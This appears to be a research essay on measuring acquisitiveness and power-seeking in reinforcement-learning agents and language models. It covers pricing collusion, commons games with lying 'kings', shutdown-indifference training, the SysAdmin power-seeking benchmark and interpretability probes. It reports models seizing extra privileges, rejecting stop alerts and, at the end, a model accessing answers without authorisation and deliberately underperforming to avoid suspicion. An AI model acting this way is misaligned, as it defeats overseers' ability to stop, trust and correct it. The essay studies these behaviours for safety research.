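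A useful control would pair Q-learners from two separate training runs. If they also failed to collude, the cause would be unfamiliarity with each other rather than the difference between a table and a language model. The published results also don't include two Q-learners that trained together, so they don't show whether Q-learners colluded more or less than the language models in this version of the market.

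Sellers can still collude when paired with an unfamiliar model. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-weight model with a 14-billion-weight version, prices ended 21% above the competitive level, although the sellers took more than twice as long to settle.

### One price, several causes

A pair of Q-learners and a pair of language models can both end up charging 1.80, and a researcher who records only prices would see the same behaviour. The Q-learners may have learned to punish price cuts, or their exploration may have kept them from discovering that undercutting is profitable. The language models started with ideas about price wars, some perhaps from economics texts, and the prompt influenced which ones they used.

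The two explanations predict different responses when a researcher changes the experiment. The table lists the studies' findings, including results that Keppo and colleagues and Bichler and colleagues cite from other researchers.

| Change | Q-learners | Prompted language models |
|---|---|---|
| More random exploration in training | No collusion (Abada and colleagues) | Does not apply |
| Hide the rival's past prices | Prices can still end up high (Lambin) | With one seller unable to see them, the excess falls from 22% to 7% (Keppo and colleagues) |
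| Make both sellers less patient | Less collusion (Calvano and colleagues) | With a discount factor of 0 in the prompt, the excess disappears (Keppo and colleagues) |
| Reword the instructions | Does not apply | Large changes in price (Fish and colleagues) |

Patience seems to be the only similarity between the two kinds of agent, and it may be superficial. The discount factor is part of a Q-learner's updating rule, but a language model receives it as a number in a prompt and may not do the corresponding arithmetic. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to their second prompt saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often.

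Keppo and colleagues' results with GPT-5-mini, from five runs per condition, give another reason for doubt. Two patient sellers settled at an average price of 2.31, far above what a monopolist would charge. At that price each earns about 23.9 per round, hardly more than the 22.2 available at the competitive price. Two impatient sellers charged only 1.05, which brings in about 2.3 per round. Either could have more than tripled its profit in that round by raising its price to 1.30.

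Neither pair behaved as the discount factor implied. The prices look more like what a model might write for a character described as patient or impatient. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the patient pair's prices from 2.31 to 1.04 without any training.

The same could easily happen with surplus resources. A Q-learner and a language model could buy a second machine in the coin economy at the same rate even if the order reward affected them differently.

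### A resource that can run out

Researchers have studied a more direct form of the problem, taking too much, in both kinds of agent. They used what economists call a commons, in which several users share a stock that regrows, such as fish in a lake. Each user gains by taking more, but the stock collapses if together they take too much.

From-scratch agents have to cause a collapse to learn about it, as the tree-chopping agent described earlier did. That agent had the trees to itself, so it bore all the consequences of chopping too many.

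Perolat and colleagues (2017) put several independent learners in a similar position. Their agents gathered apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and each agent could fire a beam that removed a rival from the game for a while. As the agents became competent, they stripped the area of apples and earned less. Later they learned to keep rivals away with the beam, and the apples lasted longer because fewer agents were harvesting at once. A researcher who measured only the number of apples left could easily have mistaken the exclusion of rivals for restraint.

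The corresponding work on language models began with GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Borah (2026) reports in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and that most failures came from not reasoning about long-term consequences. All the agents in GovSim had equal power, and Borah studies what happens when one has more.

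In Borah's game, four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round the remaining money doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remains the pool is gone for good. An agent that takes z dollars and leaves R dollars in the pool, after everyone has taken their share, earns

$$\frac{z}{3} + \frac{R}{4}$$

in that round. A dollar taken from the pool is worth 33 cents to the agent who takes it. A dollar left there is worth 25 cents to each of the four. Taking it therefore gains the taker about 8 cents and costs the other three 75 cents between them. The group can take up to $60 per round from a full pool without shrinking it, or $15 each.

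Borah compared four arrangements. In the first, the agents have equal power and each can take at most $30 per round. In the second, one agent is a boss, who moves last and sees what the others took but has the same limit. In the third, one agent is a king, who also moves last and may take everything left. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool before they choose, and may lie. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each model and arrangement.

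| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal power, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie.

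GPT-5's results depended on the limit. The pool survived every run with a boss but lasted fewer than four rounds on average with a king. Anyone who had tested GPT-5 only under a limit of $30 would have concluded that it manages shared resources well.

Taking everything is usually a mistake for a king, even a selfish one. Suppose the other three each take $15 from a full pool, which leaves $75. A king that takes all of it earns $25, and the game is effectively over. A king that also takes $15 earns $20 that round and the pool refills, so it earns $240 over 12 rounds. Taking everything is more profitable only in the last round. In the surviving runs that Borah presents in detail, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 roughly followed this strategy, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

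On average, GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed almost immediately. The four agents together earned $42 in a typical game, compared with $953 for four GPT-4o agents. This is closer to acquisitiveness than anything in the pricing studies, because the king took far more than was in its own interest.

The model correctly answered all 50 separate questions Borah asked about how much an agent could sustainably take, so it had the relevant knowledge. But its play did not match its answers, which is a reason to be cautious about Thorstad's evidence from asking GPT-4o about hoarding keys.

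Borah set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so five runs of the same game may be less informative than five independent runs. Borah also kept names and personal details out of the role descriptions to avoid stereotypes, but the word "king" may still suggest to the models how to behave.

The two kinds of agent also had different information. Borah's prompts explained how the pool regrows and how the payoff works, whereas a from-scratch harvester has to discover both. If a from-scratch agent exhausts the resource early in training, it may not have learned yet that the resource can run out. GPT-4o-mini exhausted the pool even though its prompt explained how the pool regrows.

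### Prompted or trained?

In both the pricing and the commons studies, the from-scratch agents learned from reward in the environment and the language models did not, so any difference between them could come from the kind of agent or from the training. The table shows which combinations of agent and training the studies cover.

| | No training in the environment | Trained in the environment |
|---|---|---|
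| From-scratch agent | Acts at random | Q-learners in the market, Perolat and colleagues' harvesters |
| Language model | The pricing and commons agents | Not covered by these studies |

Comparing a Q-learner with a prompted language model changes both the kind of agent and how it is given the goal, because the Q-learner receives profit as a reward while the language model is instructed to maximise it. The comparison in the right-hand column would isolate the kind of agent, since both the Q-learner and the language model would have learned from profit in the same market.

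A prompted model learns during a game even though its weights stay the same, because it sees the results of earlier rounds and can adjust its next price. Garra's experiments suggest that such a model also responds to incentives. A warning against high prices in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. When Garra instead changed the sellers' payoffs to reflect the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging, prices under Fish and colleagues' first prompt fell close to the competitive level.

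A prompted model loses what it learned in one game when the next begins, unless someone copies the history across. Reinforcement learning changes an agent's weights, so a habit can persist after the conditions that rewarded it have ended. A prompted model has not been trained on rewards in the environment, so it cannot carry over such a habit.

Training could push a language model toward higher or lower prices in the market, and the opponents it trains against could matter as much as the reward or the kind of agent. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, when both sellers used the same prompt, they earned more with the first prompt than with the second. Training a model against copies of itself might therefore reinforce high prices. When the sellers used different prompts, the one that charged less earned more, so training against a fixed, high-priced rival would probably teach the model to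 undercut.

### Rewarding indifference to running time

Like money, a longer running time can be useful for most goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories). Their agents were the gridworld agents mentioned earlier, which could press a button to make a game longer.

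As the name suggests, DReST reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length. A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose an agent plays ten games and can make each one short or long. A game is worth 1 if the agent collects everything available in a game of that length, but each earlier game of the same length multiplies the payment by 0.9. An agent that always chooses long games earns

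$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots + 0.9^9 \approx 6.5$$

An agent that cannot remember its earlier games does best by choosing each length with probability one half, which earns about 8.0 on average. It must still collect everything it can within each game to get the full payment.

Cullen and colleagues score agents on Neutrality and Usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length, and Usefulness measures how well it does its task. According to Thorstad, agents trained with DReST scored near the maximum on both in gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

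Those gridworld agents had no preference between long and short games before training began. A language model might already strongly prefer the longer game, and training would then have few chances to reinforce choosing the short one. Its choice could also depend on whether the prompt called the short option "a shorter game" or "being shut down", so a fair test would need to try both descriptions before and after training. The test would also have to hide the record of earlier games, because a model that could see it might alternate between long and short. Alternating earns about 8.2 in the simplified example, slightly more than choosing at random, but would not show that the model was indifferent.

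## Does learned acquisitiveness carry over to new tasks and to frontier systems?

If training produces an agent that keeps buying machines in the coin economy after its order is safe, a researcher would want to know whether the agent also gathers too much in other environments. Developers of frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, would want to know whether their own training could have the same effect.

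The answer for new tasks can differ from the answer for frontier systems. An agent might hoard in every available environment and still be a poor guide to frontier models, because its training was so unlike theirs. Another agent might hoard only in the coin economy, even though the same kind of reward would also make much larger models hoard.

### Moving a from-scratch agent

The survival-game agents that Ji and colleagues trained have a first network layer with weights for exactly 1,345 inputs, so they cannot process an observation from the coin economy, which might have only four numbers (coins, machines, the current step and the size of the order). A researcher could fill the other 1,341 places with zeros, but the network would then process the number of coins with weights it had learned for something like a nearby tree. The action that means "sleep" in the survival game might also mean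 "buy" in the coin economy.

New input and output layers would fix the mismatch, but they would start with random weights and need training in the second environment. Any hoarding there could then come from the new training.

Most transfer tests of from-scratch agents therefore stay inside one simulator and change its contents, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. In a simulated economy, the agent's observation could include inputs for four goods, but the agent would receive orders for only three of them during training. If it also overstocked the fourth good when an order for it first arrived, its habit would extend beyond the goods that had earned reward. The fourth good would still have to be present during training, because otherwise the network's weights for it would remain random.

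A language model can attempt any task that a researcher can describe in text. For example, a researcher could recast the coin economy as a computing business in which a server costs 10 credits and earns 1 credit an hour, and a bill of 90 credits is due at hour 60. The trained model can play this version immediately, although it may not play it well.

### What language-model agents carry over

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models in one environment and tested them in others. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and five text environments. In WebShop the agent looks for a product that matches a customer's description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In ALFWorld it does household chores, in TextCraft it makes items as in Minecraft, and BabyAI is a grid world. The table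 shows how the larger model's scores changed, in points out of 100.

| Trained on | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |

On average across the five training environments, the larger model gained 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in other environments. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively.

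These averages include some large effects. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both environments require good search queries. Training on BabyAI instead lowered it to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's learned dependence on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. However, the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list cannot be the whole explanation.

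*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly losses. Its authors work at Meta and are a different team from the one that trained the Freeciv agent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory), with three seeds per experiment. The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations of its tasks, mixed with examples from ALFWorld and WebShop that the model had generated itself. The table gives the model's success rates in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

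| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell. The researchers also tried a starting model trained with only 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop and no demonstrations. Four of its six scores in other environments fell, and two rose slightly.

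Results were opposite in the two studies even for the same pair of environments. After training on ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' larger model scored 5.7 points higher on WebShop, while the Llama model in the table scored 7.8 points lower. The models and their earlier training differ, so a researcher testing whether hoarding transfers should try more than one model here too.

Realism did not make a training environment better for transfer. Household chores look more like real work than pushing boxes around a grid, but training on ALFWorld hurt performance in other environments more than training on Sokoban did. Liu, Guan and colleagues think transfer depends on how much information the agent must process at each step and how long a plan the task requires. Four environments are too few to establish this by comparison, so they tested the amount of information directly by adding irrelevant details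 to the observations in about half of the training games. With these details, the model trained on WebShop scored 25.8 on ALFWorld instead of 17.0.

The coin economy's lack of realism may therefore hinder transfer less than it seems to. Varying its irrelevant details during training would be an easy way to make what the model learns less specific to that game.

### Measuring the habit separately from the skill

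Both studies measure skill. In the coin economy, an agent succeeds completely whether it fills its order with one machine or twenty, so the success rate cannot show whether a habit of gathering has carried over. Skill and habit can also diverge, as they did in CoinRun.

To test the habit, the researcher needs a position in the new environment where the agent has already secured its task and can still buy more. The researcher can then compare the order and sham arms as before. If the order arm bought the extra machine 30 percentage points more often than the sham arm in the coin economy, and the extra server 6 points more often in the computing business, about a fifth of the effect would have carried over.

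The test also requires an agent that can act competently in the new environment. Xi and colleagues' larger model often failed to use valid actions in WebShop after training on BabyAI. If an agent that had learned to hoard failed in the same way, it would buy nothing extra, and a researcher might conclude that the habit had disappeared. Even a competent agent may stop gathering in a new environment simply because it has learned to pursue whatever earns reward.

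Xi and colleagues' analysis of failures comes closer to measuring habits than anything else in either study. They used GPT-5-mini to sort failed attempts into eight types. In SearchQA, guessing or making up an answer accounted for 24% of errors among agents trained in that environment and 21% among agents trained in others. The similar figures might mean that training in any of the environments teaches a model to guess. But Qwen2.5 may have guessed just as often before training, and we can't tell without figures for the untrained model.

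### Later training can erase the trait

A frontier model goes through many rounds of training, so a habit learned in one round may not survive the next. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this with a trait of Qwen3-32B. Other researchers had trained the model to answer questions in light of a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to choose murder or exfiltration (moving data out without permission) in fictional scenarios. De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions and answers that the model had written itself, none of which concerned the trait.

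At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of the effect. A second version lost 39%. It was trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, a step called midtraining, before it was trained on examples. Both versions recovered on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the loss. Each result comes from a single training run.

To see what such losses would mean for hoarding, suppose a model originally buys the second machine in 20% of games and training raises this to 70%. Losing 88% of that increase would bring the rate down to 26%, while losing 39% would bring it down to about 50%.

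This trait was desirable, and the original researchers had installed it by supervised fine-tuning. Hoarding learned from a reward might last longer or fade faster. De la Fuente and Conmy also did not test whether the trait survives later reinforcement learning.

The transfer studies give some evidence about whether what a model learns through reinforcement learning survives later training, though only for skills. Xi and colleagues trained a model on WebShop until its score stopped improving, at 86.5, and after further training on TextCraft it still scored 86.3 on WebShop. Liu, Guan and colleagues used 20 steps of reinforcement learning to raise a model's WebShop success rate from near zero to 34.4%, but later training on Sokoban reduced it to 15.0%. A model first trained on demonstrations lost much less, falling from 38.3% to 34.0%. A skill may survive better if the model learned it thoroughly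 or through more than one kind of training, and the same could be true of a habit.

A fragile organism can give misleading results about safety techniques. Suppose a researcher trains the organism with the 70% hoarding rate on new safety examples, and the rate drops to 26%. Training on ordinary instructions might have lowered it as much, so the researcher would need a control arm that gets an equal amount of unrelated training. If hoarding drops there too, the organism is a weak stand-in for a model whose hoarding persists through everything its developer normally does, which is the case developers most need to prepare for.

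Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's internal activity, and that simple tools can reveal the subject. A habit that a frontier model picked up during broad training might be much harder to spot, which is another reason for caution.

Most from-scratch agents are never tested for persistence, because they train in only one stage. A researcher could add a second stage in the same simulator, with tasks that don't involve machines, and then return the agent to the coin economy. As far as I can see, this would take little extra work and would show whether learned acquisitiveness is fragile only in language models.

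### The argument from resemblance

People who prefer language models as test subjects often argue that a result is more likely to hold for frontier models if the test subject learned in a similar way. This is reasonable, but it leaves open which similarities matter. Frontier models are trained on an enormous amount of text, on examples to imitate and on rewards, while from-scratch agents are trained only on rewards. If acquisitive behaviour comes mainly from reward, that one similarity may be enough.

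Harris (2026), in *Power seeking agents will likely be developed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that rewards will increasingly shape what language models want. The argument begins with pretraining, which adjusts a model to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where x_t is token number t in a document and π is the probability that the model gives it. The earlier tokens come from the document, so nothing the model does can change them. Suppose the document describes a shopkeeper who buys a machine. The model learns to predict the purchase, but it gets no credit if the purchase makes the next page easier to predict. Harris describes such a model as consequence-blind. It may imitate someone who seeks power, but pretraining gives it no reason of its own to do so.

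In reinforcement learning, the earlier tokens are the model's own actions, and training reinforces actions that lead to more reward later. Harris expects models to attend more to consequences as developers devote a larger share of compute to reinforcement learning, use longer tasks, and choose tasks that require more general problem-solving. Such models would seek power because power helps to achieve most outcomes.

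In the coin economy, whether an agent has reason to buy machines depends on the length of the game. If the reward is the number of coins at the end, a machine never earns back more than its price in a game of ten steps or fewer, so an agent has no reason to buy one. In the 60-step game, the same reward favours buying machines.

Harris concedes that current models have some protection. Pretraining comes first and seems to shape a model more strongly than reinforcement learning does. A decent character also does little to hurt performance on maths problems, so training creates little pressure to remove it. But Harris expects developers to overcome this protection, because agents that pursue outcomes are useful for things like making money and improving AI.

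The step from pursuing outcomes to seeking power is the weakest part of the argument. Thorstad's objection to instrumental convergence applies here, and Krakovna and Kramar's result in favour of instrumental convergence rests on simplifying assumptions. An agent that attends carefully to consequences might also notice that a second machine makes no difference to its order. Harris suggests that logging in to a server at the start of a task could be an early form of power-seeking, but if the task requires the server, logging in is evidence of competence, just as buying the first machine is.

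A more worrying version of the argument would start from uncertainty. Most long tasks can go wrong, so a reserve usually helps, and an agent trained on thousands of such tasks may learn to build a reserve every time. It might then keep doing so on tasks where nothing can go wrong. Harris's argument makes this plausible, but only an experiment could show how often it happens.

### Evidence that traits come from earlier stages

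Evidence from Google's Gemini models points the other way, at least for now. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal Google DeepMind report from June 2026, compares released models with versions that had no reinforcement learning. The researchers made these versions by giving the pretrained Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They measured how often the released and SFT-only versions made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma, refused a harmless request, answered a harmful one or cheated on a programming task. They also ran both versions on 50,000 prompts from real users.

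The versions without reinforcement learning behaved very much like the released ones. The researchers conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, though they warn that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

In the comments on *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, one reader suggested that Google may be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, and that the dilemma tests may miss the traits that reinforcement learning affects. Each test is a single prompt, so a model has no chance to accumulate anything over time. Another reader asked what counted as supervised fine-tuning. The answer matters because the example responses could come from models already trained with reinforcement learning, in which case rewards would have influenced the traits indirectly.

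Traits from supervised fine-tuning can also be difficult to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that deleting training examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. One of the traits studied was blackmail, which appeared in a highly contrived test. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) found that the effects of pretraining text also persist through later training, though they weaken. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues did not test the kind of reasoning training that frontier models receive.

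Harris and the Google researchers could both be right. Harris's forecast concerns models with more reinforcement learning on longer tasks, and today's Gemini may still have the protection that Harris describes. Google could test the forecast by repeating its comparison as training changes, using tests long enough for a model to accumulate something. The forecast would look much stronger if the released models began to gather more than the versions without reinforcement learning, and weaker if the two stayed alike despite much longer training tasks.

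### What this means for from-scratch results

If Harris is right, results with from-scratch agents become more informative about frontier models as reinforcement learning takes up more of those models' training. An experiment showing which rewards and game lengths lead to surplus buying would be evidence about a growing influence on frontier models. It would probably still overstate the effect on current models, because a from-scratch agent has no pretrained character to restrain it.

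The Gemini result suggests that the most important influences on a model's character come from training stages that a from-scratch agent doesn't go through. If other model families are similar, developers could learn little from a from-scratch hoarder about how much their current models hoard. Fine-tuning a language model with rewards might not help much either if the researcher used the same starting model every time.

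From-scratch results would still be useful for testing general claims. For example, a well-controlled from-scratch experiment could refute the claim that agents rewarded only for filling an order never learn to buy surplus machines. The refutation would hold regardless of how Gemini behaves, but the experiment could not show how often a frontier model would buy surplus machines.

### How often frontier models seek power unprompted

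*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured how often frontier models seek power without being trained or told to. Seven models each acted as system administrator on a simulated Linux computer. Each run consisted of ten tasks in one long conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. A task might be to create an account called "auditor" that can only read log files. A model that also gave itself administrator rights without a password would count as seeking power.

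The researchers define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. They ran each model ten times under each of four conditions. In one, the prompt included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In another, it included a statement that people would review the model's work for shortcuts. A third condition included both statements and a fourth neither. The total was 7 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 2,800 tasks.

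Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, flagged 51 tasks (1.82%). The rate was 2.00% with neither statement in the prompt, and the termination warning did not raise it.

Human reviewers then rejected 11 of the flagged tasks, which left 40, or 1.43% of all tasks. They checked only a sample of the other 2,749, found nothing that the judge had missed, and assumed that the rest were also harmless. Because the rate is so low, it could change a lot if that assumption is wrong. For example, if they had checked 200 tasks, the judge could still have missed power-seeking in up to about 1.5% of the unflagged tasks, or about 41 cases, which is roughly as many as the reviewers confirmed.

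To check the judge, the researchers instructed a model to acquire extra privileges and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs, which shows that it can detect blatant power-seeking, but subtle cases may be harder to detect.

The table gives the corrected rate for each model, along with the uncorrected rate for resource acquisition, the category closest to acquisitiveness.

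| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Resource acquisition, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.28% | 3.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.0% |

The figures for individual models are not very reliable. Resource acquisition is one kind of power-seeking, yet GPT-5-mini's rate for it is far higher than its overall power-seeking rate, even the uncorrected one (0.8%). This is probably because Azarm and colleagues used separate judges for the individual categories and a combined judge for the overall figure. If so, changing the judge can change a model's rate severalfold.

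Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for about 24 of the 51 flags. Azarm and colleagues think some of its behaviour was confusion, because it saw the list of upcoming tasks and started on them without instructions. Their correction assumes that the judge wrongly flags about 0.4% of harmless tasks for every model. If most of the 11 rejected flags were Gemini 2.5 Pro's, its true rate would be closer to 3%.

The low overall rate also depends on what the researchers counted. During some runs they sent a security alert, with the correct code, that told the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts at manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification, although they look like resistance to oversight. The separate count is defensible because a model may have good reason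 to distrust an unexpected message, but someone who read only the 1.82% figure would get too favourable an impression of how these models respond to being stopped.

The judge flagged power-seeking more often in longer tasks, with a rate of 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. Longer tasks give a model more chances to seek power, and they were also harder, so the difference only weakly supports Harris's view that long tasks encourage power-seeking. Even the longest tasks were short compared with a job that lasts days.

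The results apply to Linux administration and to models that are no longer the newest. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. These cases are a reminder that a model can do well on one measure and still misbehave as an agent, though they are not about gathering resources.

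If the average resource acquisition rate of 0.87% is accurate, the behaviour occurs in about one task in 115. Detecting even a doubling of that rate would take roughly 2,700 tasks in each arm, and more if tasks from the same conversation resemble one another. This is a good reason to study test subjects that show the behaviour often.

A language model could also attempt the SysAdmin tasks before and after it learns to hoard in the coin economy. If it acquired unneeded resources much more often afterwards, and a model trained with a sham reward did not, the habit would have carried over to a kind of work that frontier agents do. The model would need to be reasonably good at the tasks, however. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record of the seven models partly because it gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns, and a small model might look harmless for the same reason.

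## What can be read from inside each kind of agent?

An agent that buys a second machine in the coin economy may value machines for themselves. It may instead have misjudged how many coins its order needs or, if it is a language model, expect a better score for a bigger business. The record of purchases could look the same in each case. Researchers can look for further evidence in the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes to turn an observation into an action. If the agent is a language model, they can also read the text it writes.

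### A maze network with several goals

A small from-scratch network is small enough for people to examine its parts one by one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) does this for one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a network with 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

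The researchers first studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and another path. Predictions based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths split, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the length of the walk, which suggests that cheese nearby in the image prompted the agent to pursue it.

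About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of these channels, the researchers saw high values at the cheese's location. To test the effect of these 11 channels, they replaced their values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, though something else in them also has a small effect.

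The researchers then changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting it to 5.5 at a location they chose. Without any retraining, the agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped only slightly, raising the average probability of each step towards the chosen square from 0.647 to 0.695 in small mazes. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have also tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

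The researchers could also make the agent ignore the cheese by computing how the agent's activations differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracting that difference during play. But this was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network, so a similar edit for machines might only stop the agent from detecting them.

### Plans in Sokoban

Two studies from 2025 looked for plans in networks trained to play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, their network holds 32 numbers in each layer. A probe gives each possible answer k a score

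$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of weights that the probe has learned. The answer with the highest score wins. One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Probes that read the activations did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had worked out something about its own future moves.

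To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues added w_k to the activations, which makes the network represent answer k more strongly. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the vector for "never" along the short route and a vector pointing onto the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34%.

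Redirecting a box was harder. Edits in the last layer succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 4% for random vectors, but edits in the first layer succeeded in only 56%, compared with 32% for random vectors.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan in the same type of network without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 directly stored future movements. When the researchers erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still caused a 41.3% drop, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels erased. The researchers found similar channels in networks trained from four other seeds.

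### An equivalent test for resources

None of these studies looked for a goal of gathering resources, but their methods suggest how to do it. In the coin economy, the useful quantity to look for is the surplus the agent will have at step 60 if it buys nothing more:

$$S = c + (1 + m)(60 - t) - q$$

where c is the number of coins, m the number of machines, t the current step and q the size of the order. In the test position, S is 10 + 2 × 55 − 90 = 30.

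A researcher could train a linear probe to predict S from the activations in many positions. The formula multiplies machines by time, which a linear probe cannot do from the four inputs alone. If the probe does much better with the activations than with those inputs, it may be reading something the network has calculated. But even an untrained network mixes its inputs in ways that could help a probe, so agents from the sham arm should serve as a second baseline.

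The reading in the test position would then help explain the purchase. If the network represents S as −20, the agent may be buying because it wrongly expects to miss the order, which is a mistake in planning. If the network represents S as about 30, the purchase would be much better evidence of acquisitiveness.

The researcher should also edit the estimate. Suppose the order is for 150 coins, so the agent needs the second machine. If the agent buys only to fill orders, shifting its activations until the probe reads a surplus of 30 should stop the purchase. If it still buys, it may value machines, or the edit may have changed activations that its policy never uses. Before concluding that the agent values machines, the researcher would therefore need to show that the same edit stops purchases in agents known to buy only to fill orders, such as agents trained with a small charge for every unneeded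 machine.

The coin economy is less convenient to study with these methods than a maze. The maze and Sokoban networks keep separate activations for each part of the board, so researchers could see what a channel tracked by laying it over a map. A gathering game on a grid, like the one in *The AI Economist*, would be more suitable. A researcher could move the network's internal marker for wood and see whether the agent goes to fetch the wood when there is no time left to sell it.

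### What a language model writes about itself

Most recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and this can reveal a motive that nobody thought to look for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It wrote that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A from-scratch agent could not provide this kind of evidence because it does not write out its reasoning.

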